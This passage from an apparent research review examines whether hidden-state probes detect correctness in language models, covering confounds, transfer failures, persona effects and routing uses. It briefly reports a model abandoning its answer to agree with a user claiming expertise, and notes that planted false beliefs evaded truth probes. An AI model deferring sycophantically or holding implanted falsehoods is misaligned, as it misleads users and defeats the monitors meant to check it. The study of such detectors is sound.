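Even a small difference in AUC can matter for the remaining errors. Qwen3-4B misjudged 82 conclusions, and the probe classified 52 of these correctly. But the probe was 95.0% accurate overall, so it made about 60 errors, including 30 that the model also made. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would correct 52 errors and introduce about 30 new ones.

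When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to answer with the letter A or B, the output margin's AUC fell to 0.03 for one order of the options. This means the margin ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, which no threshold can repair. The margin can also rise because a conclusion is plausible. Since the signal appears in the output, it can be used without access to the hidden states, but its presence there is little evidence of whether the model checked the argument.

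### Hidden knowledge of facts

Gekhman and colleagues found hidden knowledge on factual questions using a measure that depends only on how answers rank. Moving a threshold doesn't change the ranking, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain their finding. The corresponding quantity in the logic task is the probe's advantage in AUC, which was only 0.008 at 8B.

In one of the paper's examples, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. The model gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" a probability near zero. When asked to judge the answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and the incorrect "BMW Group" the same probability of being true, 0.980. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above the four incorrect ones.

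The probe's highest score was 0.465, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged every answer, including the correct ones. Like the output margin, a probe can rank answers well and still need its threshold adjusted.

The design makes some shortcuts unlikely. The training and test questions shared no subjects or answers, so the probe couldn't reuse facts from its own training. The researchers also avoided invented wrong answers, because a model usually assigns these low probability, and a probe trained on them might learn to detect probability instead of correctness.

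Their solution removes only part of that risk. Each training pair contained a correct answer that was the model's default choice and a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common. The correct answer was therefore usually the more probable one. In tests, ranking answers by the model's probability did worse than using the probe, which suggests the probe had learned more than which answer was more probable.

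The probe therefore finds information that the tested output scores miss. As with Blaenavon, though, a weak stored association could explain the ranking without any verification. The gap also varies widely between models. The probe measured 48% more knowledge than the best output-based score for Mistral 7B, but only 12.5% more for Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested.

Whether a hidden-state score outperforms the model's own probability also depends on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares Qwen2-7B's own probability that an answer is true with a score based on how close a hidden state is to the average for correct or incorrect answers. On three standard datasets, the model's probability reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95, and the hidden-state score did about equally well. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the AUC was 0.48 for the model's probability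 and 0.93 for the hidden-state score.

The large gap on TruthfulQA seems to conflict with the poor detection of associated hallucinations, where a model is also confidently wrong. The wording of the answers may explain some of the difference. Correct answers in TruthfulQA often deny a popular belief, such as by saying that nothing happens, and a probe could learn to recognise denials. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would show how well wording alone separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

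### An earlier explanation

Earlier work also suggested that probes succeed partly by correcting badly scaled outputs. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with direct questions in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate on all three datasets, by margins of less than 1 to more than 20 percentage points. The researchers attributed much of this advantage to the probes' better calibration.

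Probes and model outputs rarely contradicted each other with high confidence, except on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims. Such contradictions should be common if models conceal answers they have represented correctly. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was uncertain. Each method got some questions right that the other missed, and a weighted average of the two raised GPT-J's accuracy on science questions to 90.5%, from 88.6% with the probe alone.

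Some of the models' low scores look like the threshold failure in Qwen3-0.6B. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, both models scored 61.8%, about what a model would get by always answering yes. On CREAK, GPT-J scored 50.4% and the probe 71.0%. A fitted threshold might have closed part of these gaps, but the published accuracies alone aren't enough to confirm it.

The comparison also gave probes an advantage, since they learned from thousands of labelled answers and the models received none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on CREAK, but did 1.7 points worse on BoolQ. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which predicts when a model's physics answers depend on shortcuts, recommends training the output-based score on the same data as the probe before comparing the two. In that paper, the probe's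 AUC was 0.033 higher than a trained output-uncertainty score's, but the confidence interval (−0.074 to 0.141) was too wide to establish an advantage for either method.

### Clues in the written answer

In the logic and maze tasks, the model only judged answers that researchers supplied. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, and two language models judged whether each conclusion was correct. Probes appeared to detect correctness, but so did a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness.

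For the 4B model, the ten features reached an AUC of 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness, compared with 0.818 for hidden states. Under a lenient standard, the AUCs were 0.970 and 0.837. Combining the features with the hidden states gave no improvement. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone could recognise without access to the hidden states.

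The labels can also create a false signal. An earlier version of the test counted an answer as correct if it contained enough of the expected keywords. This rule accepted 15.7% of the answers, but only 5.5% of all answers met the strict standard, so at least 65% of the accepted answers were wrong by that standard. Longer answers have more chances to include a keyword, so a probe that detects length can predict the label without any information about correctness. Testing on new arguments doesn't expose the problem, because longer answers have the same advantage there. With these labels, the probe reached an AUC of 0.856 and the ten text features reached 0.870.

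Probes that read the hidden state before the model started writing could use a different shortcut, the difficulty of the problem. Four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than any of these probes. The hidden states may still contain information about correctness, but a probe's success at predicting errors is weak evidence of this when the question or the written answer predicts them equally well.

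Other recent comparisons also find small gains from hidden states. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe reached an AUC of 0.81 on written reasoning, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a text-only baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less over features of the prompt, a difference within the variation between test runs, but improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or invent an answer by 7.4 points. The paper suggests that hidden states must contain the decision to refuse because the model itself makes it, while correctness depends on the outside world and the model need not represent it.

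### Hard problems and wrong programs

Problem difficulty also confounds tests of correctness signals on code. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems, and nine succeed on the easy one but only one on the hard one. A score that is high for every attempt at the easy problem and low for every attempt at the hard one contains no information about the individual programs. Yet its AUC across all 20 attempts is 0.90, because it ranks 81 of the 100 pairs of correct and incorrect attempts correctly and the 18 ties count as half each. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance.

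In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained probes at several points while two models wrote programs and judged them. The table shows average AUCs for programs in Python, C++ and Java, with each probe tested on the language it was trained on.

| What the model has read | Qwen3-Coder-30B, all attempts | Qwen3-Coder-30B, same problem | gpt-oss-20b, all attempts | gpt-oss-20b, same problem |
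|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| Problem and the program it has just written | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| Problem, program and a request to judge it | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did as well as one also given the program. Nearly all of the apparent success came from recognising which problems the model could solve. For gpt-oss, seeing the program helped much more, and the probe could often tell a correct attempt from an incorrect one at the same problem.

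Question difficulty doesn't always explain the whole signal outside code either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty when comparing answers across questions, but they still separated two answers to the same question.

### Small changes to a program

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, compared attempts at the same problem from the start. They studied diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly filling in and revising partly masked text. They used a difference-of-means probe to separate programs that passed their tests from those that failed. The probe's best AUC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across six models.

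Passing and failing programs can differ in style, so the researchers also made small changes to working code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. They then compared changed programs that still passed their tests with ones that failed, matching them by the kind of change and using only programs that compile. For the model DiffuCoder-7B, the probe ranked passing programs above failing ones with an AUC of 0.670 on 392 programs from one benchmark and 0.692 on 334 from another.

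These results make a purely stylistic explanation unlikely, but the probe could still be responding partly to how common the code is. Programmers write many loops that continue while `i < n`, and changing this to `i <= n` often makes the loop run one time too many, so the failing version is also the less common one. Where the same change is harmless, both versions may be equally common. Comparing the probe's output with the probability the model gives to each changed program would help separate verification from a signal based on frequency.

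Miglani and colleagues did make such a comparison on programs the models had written themselves. For DiffuCoder, the probe reached an AUC of 0.842, and a score based on the model's uncertainty about each token reached 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token after another, the probe reached 0.677, and the probability of the program reached 0.703. The hidden states offered no consistent advantage, and adding the probe's direction to them did not reliably improve the code.

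The DiffuCoder comparison covered only 95 attempts at 19 problems. The researchers also chose the best layer using the same scores they reported, which favours the probe, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't give valid confidence intervals. A difference of 0.004 therefore can't show which score is better. The larger and more carefully matched set of changed programs is better evidence that some signal, though weak, follows correctness.

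### Controls for a claim of verification

Each control in the table rules out one shortcut but not others, so a claim of verification requires several controls together. The last control tests whether the hidden states are needed at all.

| Control | Shortcut it excludes | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the premises or replace them with those of another argument | Judging the conclusion by its plausibility alone | Phrases shared with the premises |
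| Build foils from the same words as the correct answer | Detecting rare words or added negations | A more natural arrangement of the words |
| Use correct answers to other questions as the false answers | Rejecting answers that look unlikely by themselves | Words or numbers repeated from the question |
| Include valid arguments with false conclusions and invalid ones with true conclusions | Accepting whatever agrees with known facts | Familiar argument forms |
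| Test on unseen proof patterns or problems | Memorising the training examples | Clues that all the examples share |
| Compare answers to the same question | Recognising hard questions | Uncertainty about a particular answer |
| Train a baseline on the visible text | Detecting length, format or unfinished answers | Features of the text that the baseline omits |
| Label answers by proof or thorough testing | Learning the mistakes of a crude labelling rule | Errors that the tests miss |
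| Fit a threshold or classifier to the output scores, using the same labels | Presenting information in the output as hidden | Plausibility, which can affect both scores |

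## When a detector works on new wording, topics and contexts

A detector that does well on its test set can still fail on a different kind of text, for one of two reasons. The probe may have learned a pattern that predicts correctness only in its training data, even though another pattern in the model's hidden states still separates correct from incorrect text. Or the hidden states may not separate the two at all on the new text.

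Researchers can tell these failures apart by training a fresh probe on the new kind of text. Suppose correct and incorrect answers about cities differ only in the first number of a hidden state, while answers about medicine differ only in the second. A probe trained on cities will do no better than chance on medicine, but one trained on medicine will do well, so training on labeled medical answers solves the problem. If the fresh probe also fails, either the information is missing or the model stores it in a form the probe can't detect.

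### Negated statements

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found an early case of probes failing on new wording. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a 30-billion-parameter Llama model, trained them on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the test statements were true, and five of the six probes did worse than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations about companies. The new probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts.

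They concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that coincided with truth in the training statements. One such feature would be the association between "earth" and "orbits the sun", which remains when the sentence contains "not". The label-free method of Burns and colleagues did little better on the same model. Its probes met the formula's requirements almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate, where 50% was the lowest possible score.

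Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, later trained new probes on negated statements. Negation did not affect the probes' AUC for Llama 3.1 8B, so the hidden states of this newer model separate true from false negated statements, and a probe can learn the difference if its training data include them. The early failure was probably a fault of the trained probes, though the two studies used different models.

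### Transfer between datasets

Orgad and colleagues found that little of a probe's advantage carried over between tasks, and some later studies found the same. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers that read the activity of selected neurons in six subject areas. Their average AUC was 0.783 in the area they were trained on but 0.563 in other areas. The within-area score shows that the hidden activity contained a usable signal in each area, so the classifiers failed to transfer even though a signal was available. The paper concludes that each area involves different neurons, but differences in how the datasets' wrong answers look could produce the same gap.

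In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, detectors trained on two question-answering datasets did not transfer reliably to a third, except for TriviaQA, where the results were clearly meaningful. The paper suggests that transfer was poor because the datasets differ too much in answer format and kinds of error.

Other detectors have transferred well. The detector in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses changes in a model's hidden states when selected input words change. It was fitted to trivia questions and then applied, without adjustment, to DROP, a reading comprehension test, where its AUC was 0.85 for a Mistral model and 0.71 for a Qwen model. The probes in *Grounding Probes*, which assess whether a response is faithful to its source passage, reached 0.84 to 0.94 on questions from HaluEval, a collection on which Sinha's embedding similarities had failed. The task changed little in that case,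 because both datasets pair a response with a text that should support it.

A probe's ranking can remain useful on new data even when its threshold does not. In *Grounding Probes*, the default threshold was further from the best one on the new data than on the original data. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for a larger change of subject. A probe trained only on code could detect hallucinations in ordinary language, but its scores were much less accurate as probabilities.

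Testing a probe on several tasks together can also overstate how well it works on each. The probe in *Grounding Probes* had an AUC of 0.894 on all tasks combined, but averaged 0.859 across the tasks scored separately. Hallucinations were more common in some tasks than in others, so a probe could raise its combined AUC by detecting which task an example came from.

### How far models share one truth direction

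In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for a shared signal. They trained a separate linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and also worked well on the other four.

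The same probes failed in two situations where the conversation pressured the model. In one, a user claimed to be an expert and proposed an answer, and the model abandoned its original answer to agree. In the other, researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. The AUC was about 0.55. Because the labels were reversed, a probe that still followed literal truth would have an AUC near 0. A value near 0.5 means the probe followed neither the facts nor the expectation.

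A probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind of text. Ying and colleagues argue that models contain both general truth directions and directions specific to one kind of text, and that training on a single kind may miss the general ones. They cite an earlier study in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% accuracy on new tasks, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. To find the specific directions, Ying and colleagues removed the general ones from the hidden states and trained new probes. These worked on their own kind of text but performed close to chance on the others.

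The study also measures how similar two probes are. If a and b are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the new data, the similarity is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The weighted cosine similarity gives more weight to directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. For example, suppose two probes have directions a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the hidden states' first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, with no correlation between them, the weighted similarity is 91/109, or about 0.83, and the two probes would rank most texts in a similar order.

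The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit isn't very surprising, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new texts. If probe b separates those texts well and probe a gives similar scores, a must separate them too. The measure still requires labelled examples from the new data to train probe b.

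The favourable results have two limits for error detection. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote most of the true and false statements, and the study did not match them for how plausible they look on their own, so a direction that works for all five kinds could still be tracking plausibility rather than truth. Cases where the model agrees with a user's answer test honesty more than correctness, because the answer the model gave up may have been wrong.

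### Typos, word order and translation

Haller and colleagues investigated the other kind of failure, in which the hidden states stop separating true from false. They altered the statements in four datasets and trained fresh probes on each altered version, so a drop in AUC could not come from a mismatch between old training data and new text. The alterations included:

- one to five typing errors per statement
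- stray punctuation marks, inserted as often as every five characters
- unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish

The researchers used a linear probe, a small neural network and the model's own probability that a statement is correct. On Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Across the four datasets, the neural network's starting AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. To measure how quickly the signal weakened, the researchers fitted a straight line to AUC against the average perplexity of each altered version. The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B with their standard errors. A more negative slope means a faster decline.

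| Dataset | Linear probe | Neural network | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | −0.46 ± 0.08 | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.64 ± 0.09 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −0.42 ± 0.15 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −1.25 ± 0.51 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | −0.87 ± 0.25 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −0.78 ± 0.23 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | −1.89 ± 0.51 | −1.76 ± 0.56 | −1.95 ± 0.61 |

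All twelve slopes were negative. They were about as steep on exam questions the model had answered correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the decline.

Perplexity is only an indirect measure of how familiar a text is, so Haller and colleagues checked it against the published training text of OLMo, an open model. For 12 versions of the simple statements, they counted how often each sequence of six tokens appeared in that text and took the logarithm of the average count. Versions with higher counts tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.69). AUC fell as the counts fell, with slopes of 0.91 for the neural network and 0.36 for the model's own probability. It also fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of −1.37 and −0.54 for the same model.

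### What the slopes can and cannot show

The slopes indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. The paper calls them standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor cannot go below −1, and the steepest in the study is −5.30, for Llama 3.1 70B on exam questions.

That model had the steepest slopes for both kinds of probe, which Haller and colleagues take as a sign that larger models may be less robust. But for the model's own probability, they found that larger models were slightly more robust. Another possible cause of the steep probe slopes is that altered text raises perplexity less in a larger model. Suppose AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.78 in two models, while perplexity rises by 100 in the small one and by 40 in the large one. The large model's slope is then 2.5 times as steep, although AUC fell by the same amount in both.

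A weak probe can also look robust. Gemma 3 4B appears robust, with neural network slopes all within about one standard error of zero. But its four linear slopes were 0.00 with standard errors of 0.00, which would also happen if the probe had learned nothing and scored the same on every version. Haller and colleagues recognised this problem in the smallest Llama model, whose AUC started at only 0.59, and left it out of their comparison of model sizes.

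Two features of the design may exaggerate the decline. The researchers chose the best layer for each probe on the original text and used that same layer on the altered text, so a signal that moved to another layer would appear to be lost. Some alterations may also remove information. A typo in "Vaduz" can leave a name that identifies no city, and a careful reader might struggle to read text with punctuation after every fifth character.

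For typing errors and changes to punctuation and word order, AUC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation caused a larger drop in AUC without measurably raising perplexity. One possible reason is that the model learned many of these facts mainly from English text, so ordinary French can be harder for it than altered English.

These results show that a probe's success depends on wording, but they don't show whether the signal comes from verification. Unfamiliar wording can make it harder for a model to recognise what a statement is about, which it has to do before it can check the statement. But unfamiliar wording would also weaken a signal driven by frequency.

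### Topics with more training text

Haller and colleagues found that, on the exam questions, the signal was no more robust for topics that the training text covers well, which suggests that familiarity is not the whole explanation. The table shows the neural network's results on Llama 3.1 8B for five of the 57 topics. The count is the logarithm of the average six-token count, so higher values mean more familiar phrases.

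| Topic | Starting AUC | Perplexity | Count | Average length | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 0.77 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 111 | −2.25 |
| High school world history | 0.83 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 238 | −2.04 |
| Anatomy | 0.84 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 20 | −1.01 |
| US foreign policy | 0.85 | 14.1 | 5.8 | 22 | −0.61 |
| Electrical engineering | 0.64 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 19 | −0.20 |

The two topics with the lowest perplexity in the table had the steepest declines. Question length may partly explain this, since history and medicine questions often include long passages, which tend to be easier to predict. Electrical engineering's AUC also had less room to fall because it started closer to 0.5. But anatomy and US foreign policy have similar lengths and starting AUCs, and the signal still declined faster for anatomy, which has the more familiar phrases.

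Haller and colleagues infer that more training text on a topic may do little to make a model's knowledge robust. Their measurements don't establish this, because low perplexity shows that the wording is predictable, not that the training text contained many accounts of the same fact. A model could learn a fact less robustly from a thousand repetitions of one standard phrase than from fifty statements in different words. Counting the different phrasings of each fact in OLMo's training text would test this.

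### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

A new topic can also change what a detector measures. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They defined accuracy as the probability that the original model gives to the correct option. They trained a linear probe together with small additions to each model's weights, so the method changes the model more than an ordinary probe does.

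On topics absent from the training data, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of only 0.04. The researchers then compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's answers are:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.94 and the others 0.02 each. Its consistency is 0.79 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.94 if the favoured option is correct and 0.02 if it is wrong.

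For one Qwen model tested on new medical topics, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predictions were far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test questions fell between the training categories in difficulty, while the medical and scientific tests used separate topics, such as ophthalmology or philosophy. Models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when tested on medicine or science. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions were closer to consistency on questions that were less similar to the training questions.

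Arithmetic was the only subject with closely related training and test categories, and the difficulty of arithmetic questions may be unusually easy to predict from features such as the size of the numbers. Testing on new questions about the same medical topics as the training questions would better show whether the distance between training and test categories is the cause.

Neither signal verifies the answer, since the model makes its prediction before it answers. Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to an outside observer who has learned which kinds of question the model gets right. Consistency tracking appears earlier in training and carries over to new subjects, but like comparing repeated answers, it misses errors that the model repeats. For example, *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in 13.4% of all the wrong answers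 it recorded, the model's answers were highly concentrated on the same wrong option. Nearly all of these cases were unanimous over 20 runs.

### A scholar from the year 1500

Context can change a probe's score even when the statement stays the same. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of falsehoods from that period true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Scores from linear truth probes also shifted towards "true" for these statements. A detector that relied on such a probe would therefore be less likely to flag these falsehoods just when the model started calling them true.

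Ghosh removed the truth directions from the hidden states to test whether the answers depended on them. This reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If the persona raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction in that 60-point effect would still leave the share at about 57%. A probe at the position where the model gives its answer had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answer, but removing the probe's direction reduced the effect by only 1% to 18%. A direction can therefore predict an answer closely while contributing little to producing it.

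This is compatible with Marks and Tegmark's finding that adding a truth direction changes a model's verdicts. Adding a direction tests whether it can influence the answer, while removing it tests whether the answer depends on it. A model may be able to produce the same answer through several mechanisms, and the persona seems to act mostly through another one. Ghosh is fairly confident about the persona's effect but less certain about the mechanism, and the experiments cover only linear probes.

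A persona might make a model accept the beliefs of a particular period, or it might make the model accept falsehoods in general. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* distinguishes these possibilities by comparing two statements on the same topic that are both false today, only one of which the persona would have believed. Any difference between their scores reflects the persona's beliefs rather than present-day truth.

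Probes for things other than truth may have the same problem. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that models represent traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas, and warns that probes built on the default assistant may be less accurate with other personas.

### Conditions for using a detector

Five conditions recur in the experiments where detectors worked. They apply whether a signal comes from verification or from frequency.

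- The new questions resemble the training questions. Predictions of accuracy were almost perfect for arithmetic questions close to the training set, while the hallucination-neuron classifiers did little better than guessing in a new subject area. Holding out whole topics during testing, instead of random questions, gives a more realistic estimate.
- The wording is familiar. Probes on simple statements began with AUCs of 0.96 or more and declined as typing errors and unusual word order accumulated. Developers can measure this for their own detector by altering a labelled test set.
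- The model has learned the relevant facts, and learned them correctly. In Vicidomini's study, a truth direction worked better on common facts than on a set with many obscure ones. The false claims that Slocum and colleagues trained into a model mostly passed standard truth probes.
- The labels are reliable and include examples from actual use. In one test by Villuri and colleagues, a keyword rule accepted answers that were mostly wrong, and a probe learned to predict the rule. Fresh labels also allow developers to reset the threshold, which transferred poorly even where the ranking held up.
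- The context stays the same. Probes that worked on plain statements failed when a user pressed for a different answer, and a persona from 1500 shifted their scores. A detector for a system with a custom persona needs training and testing examples that include that persona.

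## Uses in warning, retrieval, routing and selection

A system can act on a correctness score without changing the model. Before the model answers, the system can decline the question, look up sources or pass the question to a stronger model. During the answer, it can mark doubtful details or stop the model early. Afterwards, it can choose between several answers or check individual claims. Reading the score takes very little computation, so the main drawbacks are the resources the action uses and the consequences of acting on a wrong score.

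### Predicting failure from the question

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to predict whether Llama 2 7B's response to a request would be a hallucination, using the model's hidden state at the last token of the request. Across 15 types of task, the predictions were right 84% of the time on average, with 77% for translation and 96% for converting numbers. Each prediction took 0.05 seconds, while writing a response of up to 50 tokens took 3.37 seconds.

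Simpler methods did worse. When the researchers asked the model whether it could respond accurately, it nearly always answered yes. A threshold on the request's perplexity was 92% accurate for turning data into text but only 50% accurate for translation.

The network did not transfer well between tasks. After training on translation, it judged only 37.5% of ordinary questions correctly. The researchers also labelled a response only when three automatic measures of its quality agreed, which left out the borderline cases a real system would face.

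In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a difference-of-means probe on the last token of trivia questions, for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared it with each model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%, and with a classifier trained on an OpenAI embedding of the question, which contains no information about the model that will answer. The table gives AUC averaged over the six models.

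| Test questions | Stated confidence | Question embedding | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The embedding did slightly better than the probe on trivia, so a developer whose users ask familiar kinds of question may not need hidden states. The probe did better on the new factual subjects and simple arithmetic, but no method was much use on GSM8K. The probe gave robust results with only 160 labelled questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

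These scores predict whether an answer will be correct but do not verify it. For Mistral 7B, the correct birth years that scored highest were those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which suggests that the probe's scores partly reflect how famous a person is. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" tended to score lowest. The signal is therefore best understood as an estimate of whether the model knows enough to answer.

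### Deciding when to look up sources

Ji and colleagues suggested that a high predicted risk could trigger a search for documents, but they measured only the predictions, not whether these searches improved the answers. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, the model triggers the search in its own text, by writing a request when it identifies a gap in its knowledge. The system then pauses generation, runs the search and adds the results to the prompt.

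A probe could decide whether to search before the model writes anything, but a search won't fix every failure the probe predicts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, and documents would raise that to 90% for an obscure birth date but only to 35% for a long calculation. A probe trained to predict failure should give both questions the same score, although a search is far more useful for the birth date. A better search trigger would be trained on answers produced both with and without documents. It would still tend to miss confident errors about well-known people, even though a search might easily correct them.

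### Passing the question to another model

Routing sends each question to one of several models. In the simplest version, a small model answers a question unless its correctness score for that question is too low. *IntroLM* (2026) computes the score while the small model processes the prompt. If the small model then answers the question, it continues from the stored computation instead of processing the prompt again. *ReLope* (2026) applies a similar rule to questions that include an image.

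With more than two models, a router has to weigh accuracy against price. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained a separate probe for each of five options and chose the one with the highest value of

p − λc

Each model's score is p − λc, where p is its predicted chance of success, c is its average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has p = 0.80 and c = 0.1, and a strong one has p = 0.92 and c = 1. The strong model scores higher when λ = 0.1 (0.82 to 0.79), but the cheap one scores higher when λ = 0.2 (0.78 to 0.72).

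The router could choose among two models with 7 billion parameters and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort for about 70% less money. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, it matched the best option's 28 correct answers for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On GSM8K, a small maths model scored 94.5% for $0.34, while GPT-OSS at high effort scored 94.4% for $2.40, so a developer could make that saving without a probe by always using the small model.

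The probes were least reliable for the most expensive option. As GPT-OSS moved from low to high effort, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The AUC of a classifier that used only the words in the question also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58. One likely reason is that when the model reasons for longer, less of the outcome is settled by the time it has read the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their router with random choice and with a router based on text embeddings. Comparing it with a router that uses the word-based classifier would show how much of the saving depends on hidden states.

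### Routing on unfamiliar tasks

One model's hidden states can also predict whether other models will succeed. *LLM Router* (2026) uses an open model this way to predict the correctness of closed models, whose hidden states outsiders can't read. The score depends only on what the open model can infer from the question, not on what the closed model computes.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested a router on types of task that were absent from its training data. For each question, the router found the 100 most similar training questions and picked the model that had done best on them after a penalty for cost. The researchers measured similarity with either sentence embeddings or hidden states from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives accuracy minus the cost penalty, averaged over 13 penalties, on two collections of tasks.

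| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Sentence embeddings, same answer format only | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| Hidden states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

Routing with sentence embeddings did no better than always using the same model. Routing with hidden states did better, but on RouterBench, restricting the embedding search to questions with the same answer format (multiple-choice or free-form) recovered about 92% of the gain. On SPROUT, the same restriction recovered only about 27%.

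Much of the improvement on RouterBench came from better price predictions. Replacing only the embedding router's cost estimates with estimates from hidden states raised its result to 0.6965. On SPROUT, better estimates of accuracy mattered more. But when Torti and colleagues set the cost penalty to zero, no router beat the best single model on either collection. On unfamiliar tasks, these routers could save money but could not reliably find the questions that the best model would get wrong and another would get right.

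### Reasoning longer or asking a person

A model on a laptop or phone may have no stronger model to call. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to decide whether such a model should reason at length and whether a person should take over the question. One probe reads the hidden state before the answer, and another at the answer's last token. The table shows results for Qwen 3.5 4B on medical exam questions, with times calculated for a data-centre chip.

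| Policy | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 78.8% | 9.8 |
| Take the majority of three direct answers | 80.0% | 29.1 |
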